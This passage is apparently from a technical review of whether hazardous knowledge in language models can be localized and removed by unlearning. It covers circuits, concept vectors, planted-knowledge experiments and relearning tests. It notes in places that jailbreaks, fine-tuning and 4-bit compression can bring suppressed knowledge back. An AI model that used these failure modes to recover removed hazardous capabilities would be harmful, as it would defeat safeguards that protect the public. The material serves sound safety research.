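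These results are for narrow tasks with one clear answer, in GPT-2 small and even smaller models. The circuits were far from random, but two were larger than necessary. The team could remove about half the links from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect object circuit, with little effect on how well each imitated the model. Deleting unnecessary links could damage other capabilities that depend on them.

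### How much hazardous biology shares with other tasks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, estimated this sharing for WMDP. They found one circuit in Zephyr-7B for the hazardous questions and another for a retain set. They worked out which parts of each circuit are all needed together and which can substitute for each other. They then used a logic solver to look for a set of parts whose removal would break the hazardous circuit and leave the other intact. They counted parts that couldn't meet both conditions as shared.

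These are the results for WMDP biology, with four different retain sets:

| Retain set | Used only by the forget set (%) | Shared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 15.6 | 32.3 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 3.9 | 44.1 |
| Judging whether one text implies another | 5.0 | 43.1 |
| Logical operations | 4.0 | 44.1 |

The paper calls the parts neurons, but it describes its circuits as made of larger components, such as MLPs and the matrices inside attention heads. Larger components are more likely than single neurons to have several uses, so these figures probably overstate how much neurons are shared.

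In every row the two percentages add up to about 48%. The hazardous circuit therefore included nearly half of the model, and changing the retain set only changed how much of that half counted as shared. None of the four retain sets involves biology. If the retain set were general virology, the unshared part would probably be even smaller.

The circuit also may not be about biology. The figures for WMDP cybersecurity differ from those for biology by at most 0.13 percentage points. The two subjects have little content in common, but both sets use the same multiple-choice format, so the method may have found the parts of Zephyr-7B that handle such questions. Comparing the WMDP biology circuit with one for harmless biology questions in the same format would test this.

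### Single vectors for single concepts

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that some knowledge can be switched off cleanly. The researchers looked for "concept vectors", single value vectors in an MLP that promote words related to one concept. One in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand", among others.

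The team studied Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, which each have 352,256 value vectors. For each vector, they calculated which words it makes more likely. They used GPT-4 to rate how clearly the top 200 words expressed one specific topic, then reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand, which left 375 candidates. To check that a candidate had a real effect, they added random noise to it and asked the model ten questions about the candidate's concept, as well as questions about five other concepts. They kept the 285 vectors for which the noise changed the answers about the vector's own concept much more than the answers about the other concepts.

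Damaging one of these vectors had a large and selective effect. The team compared answers before and after with BLEU, a measure of shared wording on which identical texts score 1:

| Model | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Damaging a different concept's vector left the answers almost unchanged, which is a much better control than damaging a random vector with no clear role. The effect also persisted under four jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), which the team tested on ten concepts with especially specific vectors. In Llama-2-7B, enough damage to a vector could keep its concept's score below 0.05 even under attack, while the score for other concepts stayed at 0.7–0.8.

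This is good evidence that localized knowledge exists, but it doesn't show how common such knowledge is, because Hong and colleagues deliberately chose only concepts with localized vectors. They also used the same questions to choose the vectors and to test them, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. BLEU measures changes in wording, so a correct answer in new words counts as a loss. Hong and colleagues also say that ablating one vector is not enough to erase the knowledge completely, and that other parameters probably encode the concept too.

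Hazardous knowledge also differs from these concepts in ways that should make it harder to isolate. Netflix, Harry Potter and the Olympic Games are famous and have distinctive vocabularies, and the authors suspect that rarer knowledge is stored less visibly. The other concepts in the test were not chosen to be closely related, so the test would usually miss it if a vector for Harry Potter might also matter for other fantasy novels. The authors acknowledge that a developer may want to remove instructions for building a computer virus without removing everything about computers, and that this needs finer localization than they attempted.

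### One claim and its retests

In December 2025, Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* that a tiny set of neurons is linked to hallucination, where a model states something false as if it were true. Two other teams have since retested the claim. Hallucination is a tendency rather than a body of knowledge, but the same problems can arise with any region found by looking for neurons that predict a behaviour.

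Gao's team asked each model every trivia question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output as the model answered. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, penalizing it for using more neurons, and it generally used fewer than one in a thousand. In Mistral-7B, it correctly classified 78% of answers as true or false, compared with 62% for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

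They also multiplied the chosen neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the six models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, drop correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons cause general over-compliance and that hallucination is one symptom of it. However, the paper's main text compares these neurons with random ones only for detection, not for scaling, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from these neurons in particular and how much from disturbing the model at all.

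In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi's *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* repeated the search on five models and six subjects, including law, finance and computer code. It measured detection by the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers averaged 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on other subjects. Some did much worse than guessing. In one model, neurons that predicted wrong answers about code tended to predict right answers about moral questions.

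They then switched the neurons off in three of the models, with random neurons as a control. The rate of wrong answers changed by 0.2 percentage points, which is well within chance. Tripling the activations had no clear effect either. This is evidence that the neurons don't cause factual errors, but it doesn't directly refute Gao's team, who had measured compliance. The two teams also calculated a neuron's contribution differently, so they may not have selected the same neurons.

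In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested two models with 4 billion weights on three sets of questions. They confirmed that a few neurons can predict wrong answers, and they reported that switching the neurons off has a statistically significant effect. The numbers give weaker support for the second finding:

| Model and questions | Accuracy before (%) | Chosen neurons off (%) | Random neurons in the same layers off (%) |
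|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |

The significance test compared the second column with the first, not with the random neurons. In Gemma, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by more than half as much as switching off the chosen ones. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by twice as much as switching off the chosen ones lowered it. If the chosen neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models.

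Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the chosen neurons are special and found that most are not. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier limited to a few neurons keeps one of them more or less arbitrarily, so small changes in the data can change the selection. For the trivia questions, two selections of ten neurons from resampled data would typically share about six. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

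A neuron can therefore be an excellent detector without being a good target for deletion, since its near-duplicates may still do the same job. A researcher who finds neurons that predict hazardous answers should ablate those neurons, then the whole group correlated with them, and compare each effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. They should also test unrelated abilities. Cavus and colleagues did not test these, and they note that a general loss of ability could explain the drop in accuracy.

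## Testing whether knowing the location helps removal

A search and ablations may point to one region of a model as the location of hazardous knowledge. A developer who plans to unlearn that knowledge, rather than delete the region, still has to find out whether knowing the location helps. They can test this by running the same unlearning method twice, once changing only that region and once changing only a random region of the same size. If the results are equally good, knowing the location didn't help, even if the location was correct.

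### Where the doubt began

The doubt comes from research on editing, where the aim is to replace one fact in a model with another. A popular editing method called ROME alters one weight matrix in one MLP. Its designers chose the layer with causal tracing, which works like this:

1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
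3. The researcher runs the noisy version again, but restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers.

If step 3 brings the probability back to 0.462, it has recovered half of the loss, and those layers apparently carry information about the fact. Averaged over many facts, the effect was largest in fairly early layers. ROME therefore edits layer 6 by default in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights.

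Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this reasoning one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to replace the right answer with a wrong one at several layers. Edits at layer 6 did not work better for the facts that tracing placed there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

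Edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible change on average, so there was little variation at that layer for tracing to explain. But the team also tried three other editing methods and harder tasks, including erasing a fact without replacing it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

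Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same running list of numbers, so a change in one layer can override what another adds. Tracing shows where information passes through the model, but that may not be the best place to intervene.

The study measured only the edited model's answers, which is its main limitation for someone who wants to remove knowledge. An edit can change the answers while leaving the old fact in the weights, and further training might bring it back.

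### Planting knowledge in known weights

Causal tracing may also have failed because it found the wrong places. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes many alternatives, including WAGLE, which scores weights by their influence on unlearning, and CLUE, which compares circuits. But nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so these methods can't be checked against the true location. Boglioni and colleagues point out that using one method to evaluate another is circular. If two methods select mostly the same neurons, they may both be right, or they may share a bias.

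Planting avoids the problem. The researcher chooses some weights in advance, freezes the others, and trains the model on new information. Whatever the model learns must then come from changes to the chosen weights.

In an early test, Chang, Thomason and Jia (*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, 2023) planted new information in a small subset of a model's weights and checked whether localization methods could find it. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Pythia 6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights. In a second test, they used the methods to find the neurons responsible for passages that a model had memorized in ordinary training, then switched those neurons off. According to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), this often affected other memorized passages too.

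These tests measure how well a method finds a location, but not whether a correct location makes unlearning work better. Two later teams investigated that question.

### Unlearning in the true region and elsewhere

Lee and colleagues first tested existing localization methods on questions and answers about invented authors, with 10% of the data to forget and 90% to retain. Each method ranked the value vectors in the model's MLPs, and the team then unlearned the forget set by changing only the top 10% of those vectors. For comparison, they repeated the unlearning with a random 10%.

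Unlearning more thoroughly usually costs more of the retained knowledge, so a comparison at a single stopping point can favour either method. The team instead measured forgetting and retention throughout the process, plotted one against the other, and took the area under the curve. A higher score means a better trade-off:

| Value vectors changed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.529 | 0.582 |
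| Chosen by activations | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Chosen by WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |
| Chosen by MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |

Random selection did best in both models. The comparison is a little unfair to WAGLE and MemFlex, which were designed to select single weights and larger modules, respectively, and which the team adapted to select value vectors.

To find out whether a perfect method would do better, the team planted the knowledge:

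1. They trained a model on the retain set, with all weights free to change. This model is the reference for never having learned the forget set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors as the true region and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They picked another 10% at random from the remaining value vectors.
4. They unlearned the forget set in the true region, and separately in the random one.

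They repeated this with four unlearning objectives, two models and five random seeds. With one common objective, the scores for the true and random regions were 0.619 and 0.625 in Llama, and 0.639 and 0.638 in OLMo. None of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). Five runs are too few to conclude from this that the regions score equally, but the gaps were also small, averaging at most 0.018 for any combination of objective and model.

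Boglioni and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about localization in July 2026. They used the models described earlier, in which each group of invented people has its own scattered 5% of the eligible weights. The 1,200 people were in six groups, three to forget and three to retain, so the details to forget were in 15% of the eligible weights. The training data also included billions of tokens of ordinary text, which could change every weight.

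They then tried three existing unlearning methods on models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. AlphaEdit and MemFlex change only selected components, while SimNPO can change any weight. The team added a fourth method, OracleGrad, which is given the true mask, meaning the weights where the forget set was planted. It changes only those weights, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set.

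To measure whether a method changed the right weights, the team used the AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the probability that a random weight inside the true region scores higher than a random weight outside it. The score might be how much the weight changed. Suppose three weights inside the region change by 9, 6 and 2 units, and three outside change by 7, 3 and 1. The inside weight changed more in six of the nine possible pairs of an inside and an outside weight, so the AUC is 6/9, or about 0.67. A method that changes weights without regard to the region gets 0.5, and a perfectly targeted one gets 1.

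These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The last two columns show the percentage of tokens in the correct answers that the model still predicted:

| Method | AUC | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 |

Even 0.515 is a favorable estimate, because the team scored each method's changes in several ways and reported the highest AUC. OracleGrad's AUC is high by construction. OracleGrad also did much less damage than SimNPO in the larger model, where SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, and OracleGrad lowered it by no more than 1.5.

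To test whether the forgotten details would resurface, the team then fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's details and asked it 200 times for each forgotten person's details. OracleGrad leaked the least for email addresses, but SimNPO was as resistant as OracleGrad for numerical details, such as phone numbers. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model, although its AUC there was 0.500, no better than chance. Changing the right weights may help removal last, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

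### Why the two results differ

The experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Lee's team compared how well models forgot and retained, and on that measure the other experiment's results partly agree with theirs. SimNPO removed most of the email addresses, though it changed the weights that held them only slightly more than other weights. Changes almost anywhere in a model can stop it from giving an answer. In the toy network, for example, neuron R suppressed the ethanol answer without changing the stored fact.

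Lee and colleagues also trained each region to make every layer's MLP output match that of the model that had never learned the forget set. The random region could do this about as well as the true one, so training it could do more than block the final answer. But two models can have similar activations on a set of questions and still respond differently to further training. Lee's main experiments didn't test relearning, and Boglioni's team reports some of the strongest evidence for the true mask in tests of whether forgotten knowledge resurfaces.

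The two teams also planted knowledge differently. One planted it in whole value vectors with everything else frozen, and the other planted it in scattered single weights during a longer training run. Either difference could matter, but neither team varied its planting method to see whether unlearning changed.

The most serious problem is that OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in both its objective and its mask, whereas Lee's team kept the unlearning objective fixed and changed only the region. Boglioni's team also reports no run of OracleGrad's objective with a random mask of the same size. OracleGrad's advantage might therefore come from its objective, or from freezing 85% of the eligible weights, which could protect general ability regardless of which weights were frozen.

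A better experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers would plant the knowledge in a known region, unlearn it with the same objective in that region and in several random ones, and tune the settings separately for each. They would then try to recover the knowledge from each resulting model. If unlearning in the true region worked no better even then, there would be little reason to look for that region first.

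### What planting leaves out

Planted knowledge is localized because the researcher restricted which weights could change as the model learned it. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight, so there may be no compact region to find. Boglioni and colleagues found that the restriction reduced memorization even of simple facts. When each group could use only 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, the models didn't memorize enough details for the experiment to work. At 5% they did, though they still memorized fewer than models trained without the restriction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not carry over to models trained with all weights free to change.

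The planted facts are also easier to separate than hazardous knowledge would be. Nothing else in a model depends on an invented person's phone number, whereas knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen depends on ordinary virology. Boglioni's team made the task even easier by using different types of detail in the two sets, such as email addresses to forget and driver's license numbers to retain. Some methods had unlearned poorly in early trials that used the same type in both sets, which is closer to the case of hazardous biology and textbook virology.

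The "true region" is only where the weights changed during planting. The model also needs its other weights to recognize the question, retrieve the answer and print it. Changing any of these steps can prevent the answer, which is probably one reason random regions work so well.

### Random masks in image classifiers

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain without the forget set, and the retrained model is a better reference than most language-model experiments have. Two studies of image classifiers reached opposite conclusions about masks.

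*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) tested SalUn, a method that changes only the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set. These weights are known as the saliency mask. The team made a classifier forget one class of images, such as cats, by training it to give those images wrong labels. They did this with the saliency mask, a random mask of the same size, and no mask.

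All three versions stopped naming the forgotten class. To find out whether they still represented it internally, the team averaged the activations for five images of the class and checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the average for any other class. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Model | Images of the forgotten class recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with the saliency mask | 93.2 |
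| Unlearned with a random mask | 93.9 |
| Unlearned with no mask | 93.6 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 |

The team used an equivalence test, which can provide positive evidence that a difference is small, and found that the three unlearned versions differed by less than 5 percentage points (*p* < 0.001). This supports a claim of "no difference" better than the high p-values in Lee's experiment do.

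The team's explanation is that the choice of mask could make little difference. Before they applied any mask, about 92% of the squared gradient on the forget set was already in the last part of the network, so every mask left most of the change there. The saliency masks also weren't very specific. On a scale where identical masks score 1 and random ones 0.33, the masks for two different classes scored 0.397, and the overlap with a mask computed from the retain set scored 0.395.

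The team then tested this explanation by freezing the final block and the output layer, which forced all changes into earlier layers. The classifier's accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. Forgetting therefore doesn't depend on the concentration of gradients, although that concentration may explain why the original masks behaved alike. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, the location of the changes did affect the five-image test, where recovery was 59.0% after changes to the early layers and 25.5% with the saliency mask. In both cases, a simple classifier trained on the activations could still identify the forgotten class more than 90% of the time.

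The main masks covered half of the network's weights, so different masks shared many of them. Smaller masks gave similar results on CIFAR-10, but the team measured recovery with these smaller masks for only three classes. The experiments also used a single convolutional architecture, and gradients may be distributed differently in a language model.

In *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) found that location did matter. Their forget set was a tenth of the training images, drawn from two classes. They reset 16% of the weights, fine-tuned them on the remaining images, and compared the result with a classifier retrained without the forget set. The random masks they used as a control selected the same number of weights in each layer as the chosen masks, much like the matched regions used in ablation.

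The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the unlearned classifier was on the forget set than the retrained one. Zero would be ideal:

| How the mask was chosen | Chosen mask | Matched random mask |
|---|---|---|
| CritMem, which searches for critical channels one at a time | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| SalUn's rule | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| The team's own rule | 2.9 | 8.6 |

Each chosen mask outperformed its random counterpart by about 5 points, but accuracy on new images was slightly lower. The team concludes that localized unlearning works because it finds critical weights.

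But weights can be critical without being specific to the forget set. In another experiment, the team applied its rule to the whole training set instead of the forget set. The resulting classifier's accuracy on the forget set was 2.5 points too high, compared with 1.6 points too low with the tailored mask. On a second measure, which tests whether an observer can tell that the model trained on those images, tailoring reduced the error from 6.7 points to 3.3. Tailoring helped, but much of the advantage over random masks seems to come from resetting weights that matter generally, which a developer removing hazardous knowledge would want to avoid.

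The way each team changed the weights may explain why only one found an advantage. Resetting a weight destroys whatever it held, so the choice of weights largely determines what the model loses. Training on wrong labels adjusts weights until the output changes, and changing any of many different sets of weights can achieve that. If this is right, location matters more for pruning than for targeted unlearning. But the studies also differed in their forget sets, mask sizes and measures, which could explain the results instead.

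### Targeting the layers that look facts up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that localization can help in language models. It builds on earlier research suggesting that a model recalls a fact in two stages. For example, when the model reads an athlete's name, MLPs in fairly early layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the model's internal representation. Later parts of the model then extract the sport and turn it into an answer.

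Methods that measure only the effect on the output, such as causal tracing, may select the parts of the model that extract the sport rather than the parts that look it up. Changing the extraction parts can block the answer to one kind of question while leaving the sport in the activations, where a differently worded question can still retrieve it. The team therefore trained simple classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in one model and between layers 2 and 8 in two others, so the team treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup region.

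They then tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the right answer:

| Parts changed | Original question format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching, a faster approximation of tracing | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
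| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |

Output-based localization did much worse than changing the whole model. The lookup region did best, but only modestly better than changing the whole model. The random parts are a poor control because changing them barely made the model forget anything, even in the original format. In its editing experiments, the team gave random parts the training settings it had tuned for causal tracing, and unsuitable settings may also explain the failure here.

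The team also tested relearning by changing the sports the model had stored for 16 or 64 athletes, retraining it on the correct answers for half of them, and testing it on the other half. The model recovered about 20% of the original answers when the edits had been in the lookup region, and as much as 63% when they had been in parts chosen by causal tracing. However, according to the appendix, editing random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model was "competitive" with editing the lookup region. The result is good evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but weak evidence that the lookup region is better than a random choice of MLPs. The team's other tasks don't resolve this, because the models relearned almost nothing in some and everything in others.

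These results are compatible with Lee's. Both regions in Lee's planted experiment were spread at random over all the layers, so the comparison couldn't reveal an advantage for early layers over late ones. Hase and colleagues had also found that the choice of layer mattered a great deal, while the traced location of each fact added almost nothing. Knowing which layers generally look up facts may therefore be useful, even if knowing which weights in those layers hold a particular fact isn't.

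That kind of knowledge could guide unlearning, but it doesn't identify a part that a developer could delete. For one set of 16 facts, the lookup region contained 1.13 billion weights, more than a tenth of the model, and the same layers presumably look up many harmless facts. The method is also harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. A simple classifier could read an athlete's sport because there were only three possible answers. For more varied facts, Guo and colleagues had to trace which MLPs supplied the extraction parts.

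## Testing whether removal from a trained model lasts

A model that stops answering questions about pathogens may have lost the knowledge (removal), or it may still contain the knowledge without expressing it (suppression). Neuron R, for example, suppressed the ethanol answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Imagine one world in which the right answer is 1948 and another in which it is 1949. In each world, a developer trains a model and then unlearns the answer. If the answer is really gone, nobody who inspects the final weights can tell which world they came from. In the notation of information theory,

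*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning process, *Y* is the right answer and *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge. It's also impossible to calculate for a real model, so researchers use measurements that can reveal suppression but can't completely rule it out.

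### Looking for suppressed knowledge

The simplest test is to ask the model questions that were not used in the unlearning, including rephrased and translated ones. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated the weight changes that would make a small Llama model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared them with the changes for the same sentence in other languages. The overlap was 54% for German and 48% for Spanish, but only 16% for Russian and 4% for Portuguese. A test in English alone could therefore easily miss knowledge that the model still expresses in Portuguese.

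A second measurement uses probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. If a probe succeeds, that is evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Li and colleagues trained probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. In models unlearned with CUT, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and the team concluded that the method doesn't merely hide the knowledge. But a failed probe is weak evidence of removal, because suppressed knowledge may remain in weights that no longer affect the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also fail on models unlearned with RMU, although jailbreaks can still get the hazardous answers out of those models.

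Compression can also undo removal. Developers often save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This rounds the weight to one of 16 levels, which can erase small changes. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, cite earlier work in which 4-bit compression recovered up to 83% of the unlearned knowledge. They argue that most unlearning methods spread their changes over so many weights that each change is too small to survive rounding. With gradient ascent on an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the typical change was about 700 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring levels.

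Their results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Gradient ascent lowered the model's WMDP biology score from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression raised it only to 31.0%. If compression had rounded away all the changes, the score would have returned to nearly 76%. One possible reason is that some weights lie so close to the boundary between two levels that even a tiny change moves them to the other level. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, this happens to about one in 700, or more than 10 million weights in a model of this size.

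The most demanding measurement is a relearning test, in which researchers train the unlearned model further and track how quickly the knowledge returns. The natural comparison is a model that never learned the knowledge because it was filtered out of the training data. If the unlearned model regains the knowledge much faster, it probably still had some of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it, which ideally would not happen to a model retrained without that content.

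### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If researchers retrain a model on the facts it is supposed to have lost, a higher score may only show that the model has learned them again. Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem:

1. They collected facts that are independent of each other, so that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the rest. For example, knowing that Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.
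2. They unlearned all the facts.
3. They split the facts into five parts and retrained the model on four of them.
4. They tested the model on the fifth part.

The retraining data contains no information about the fifth part, so if the model's score on that part rises well above guessing, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning. The retraining works because unlearning suppressed all five parts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for four tends to undo it for the fifth.

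Many WMDP questions share information, which made the full set unsuitable, so Deeb and Roger filtered its biology and cybersecurity questions down to 785. They also used dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and birth years of invented people. They unlearned each set in Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. Their "recovery rate" was the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. In 2024, this was strong evidence that the leading methods mainly suppressed knowledge.

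The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses still has a recovery rate of 36%, so the scale effectively starts at about a third. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original model's margin above chance. The conclusion still holds after this correction.

The result was different for invented birth years that models had learned through fine-tuning and then unlearned. Recovery remained high with RMU but fell below 35% with the other two methods, about what guessing would give. Knowledge added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than knowledge from original training. If so, experiments that plant knowledge by fine-tuning could make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge. To check the design, Deeb and Roger also took a model that had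 never seen the birth years and retrained it on some of them. Its score on the rest peaked at 31%, so the facts were nearly independent.

The test can also miss suppressed knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, restoring four facts might not restore the fifth. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, which rules out many capabilities. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems helps with others.

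### The recovery fraction

A simple way to summarize a relearning test is the share of the lost score that comes back:

recovery fraction = (score after relearning − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

A value of 0 means that nothing came back, and a value of 1 means that everything did. Deeb and Roger provide a useful example in a stress test of their own method. They first taught a model invented birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they unlearned the birth years by changing only the second half, which reduced the score to 35%. Retraining on some of the birth years raised the score on the others to 83%:

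recovery fraction = (83 − 35) / (98 − 35) = 48/63 = 0.76

Unlearning didn't change the layers that had learned the facts, so it could only suppress the knowledge. Yet the fraction was 0.76 rather than 1, so a researcher who gets 0.76 on an ordinary model can't conclude that unlearning removed the other 24% of the knowledge.

The fraction is also unreliable when unlearning has barely worked. If a score falls from 60% to 58% and then rises to 59%, the fraction is 0.5, but the whole change could be noise. Comparing the rise in points instead is unfair to methods that removed more, because they have more to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) addresses this by comparing two methods at points where their forget scores were nearly equal. To find those points, it saves the model after every epoch of unlearning (one pass through the data), and it runs the relearning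 test on each saved version.

### Why one end point misleads

Even a model that never had the knowledge will learn it with enough further training, so tests of removal should measure recovery throughout training, not only at the end. In one experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a small model unlearned with RMU returned to the level of an unfiltered model after training on 13 million tokens of forget text. A strictly data-filtered model needed 92 million, about seven times as much. The RMU model therefore had a large head start, but measuring only at the end would give both models a recovery fraction of 1 and make RMU look as good as data filtering.

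A relearning test that ends too early can make removal look permanent when it is not. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model to disfavor the answers in the forget set. NPO's score on a measure of unlearning effectiveness for WMDP biology fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three epochs of relearning. With an added training objective designed to resist relearning, the score stayed at 0.74. But in a test that varied the number of relearning examples, the improved method's score fell to 0.64 with 60 examples, which is still much better than NPO alone.

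A model can also relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to removal. One is general damage to the model. To check for this in their own method, Shilov and colleagues added comparison models trained on filtered data for less time, so that these started with the same loss on general text as the model being tested. Another reason is that some methods deliberately obstruct fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise, and by trying a wide range of training settings they reached scores as high as when they fine-tuned the original model. Researchers should therefore judge a method by the fastest recovery they find, since slow relearning may only reflect unsuitable settings.

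### Five methods and the localization they assume

Lasting removal from a chosen region could be due to localization or just to a better training objective. To tell them apart, researchers need a control region of the same size, as in the experiments with planted knowledge, and a relearning test on both versions of the model. None of the five methods below has had both in full:

| Method | Where it makes changes | Control region | Relearning test on independent facts |
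|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Three neighbouring layers | None | Most of the knowledge returned |
| Selective pruning | Neurons more active on the forget set | Random neurons | None |
| MUDMAN | Weights where forgetting and retention agree | None | None |
| CIR | Uncommon directions in the MLPs | Other blocks of layers | Much of the loss lasted |
| MANSU | Five layers chosen by circuit attribution | Five random layers, tried once | None |

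### RMU: disturbing activations

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) makes the model's activations useless whenever it reads hazardous text. In the form that Atil and colleagues give, the method first picks a random direction *u* of length 1 and a distance *c*. For each token of hazardous text, with *a* as the activations in one chosen layer, the forget loss is

‖*a* − *c u*‖²

The forget loss is the squared distance between the activations and a fixed, meaningless point. Training therefore pushes the activations for texts about anthrax and smallpox towards the same point, and later layers can no longer distinguish between them. The retain loss is the same as CUT's.

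In RMU, Li and colleagues changed only the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it. They did this because it was enough and saved memory, not because of a claim about where the knowledge is stored. RMU requires only that the model can recognize hazardous text by the chosen layer. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes the changes as confined to a small window of layers, but criticizes them for treating all features within that window alike.

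RMU leaves every layer after the ones it edits unchanged, so any hazardous knowledge stored in those later layers must survive. We should therefore expect RMU to suppress knowledge rather than remove it. When Deeb and Roger ran their test on the RMU model that Li's team had released, most of the lost accuracy returned. RMU's initial success is therefore evidence that its training objective works, not that hazardous knowledge is localized.

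Even that success doesn't always carry over to newer models. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting on WMDP and retention on MMLU into one score. RMU raised that score from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B, but by no more than 0.01 for three other models. Unsuitable settings may partly explain this, since the best weight for retention varied a lot between models.

### Selective pruning: deleting specialized neurons

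Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, assume a much stronger kind of localization, in which single neurons specialize in a capability. They give each neuron the score

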